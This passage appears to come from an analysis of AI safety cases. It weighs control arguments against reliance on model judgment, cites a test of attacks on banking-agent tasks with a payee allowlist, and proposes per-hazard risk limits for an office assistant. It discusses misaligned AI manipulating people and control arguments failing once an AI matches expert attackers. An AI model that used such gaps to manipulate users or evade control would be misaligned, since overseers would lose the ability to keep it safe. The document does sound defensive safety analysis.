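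The opposite view is that safety cases will eventually have to rely mostly on the model's judgment. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which proposes safety cases for systems that might manipulate people, expects arguments from inability and control to fail as AI becomes more capable. A control argument assumes that human testers can find the best attacks available to the AI, and that assumption becomes hard to defend once the AI is as good as the experts. Clymer and colleagues expect the same progression, though they think a cautious trustworthiness argument for advanced AI will need fundamental research advances.

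When a model already resists attacks, a test can show the harm a restriction does without showing any benefit. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two models from 2026 on 20 attacked banking tasks each. No attack succeeded against either model, even without protection. Adding a list of approved payees kept the rate at zero but lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. But 20 trials without a successful attack are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent, which few banks would accept for payments.

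The two sides are partly discussing different harms. Making a model more capable doesn't add an address field to `reply`, so the argument that it can't write to strangers doesn't weaken in the way *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts, unless the model finds a bug. The argument about the text of the reply does weaken, because a more persuasive model can do more harm through text alone.

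An office that lets the assistant send replies also has to rely partly on the model's judgment, because no fixed rule can decide whether a reply is misleading. Otherwise people would have to review every reply, and the office would depend on the judgment of tired reviewers instead.

Setting a separate limit for each hazard makes more sense. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do. An office might accept a bound of 0.32 percent per attack for a reply that gives the wrong meeting time, since the user can correct it the next day. The same bound is far too high for a reply that contains the payroll, and nobody can take that reply back. The assistant should therefore not be able to open the payroll unless a person will read the reply before it goes out.
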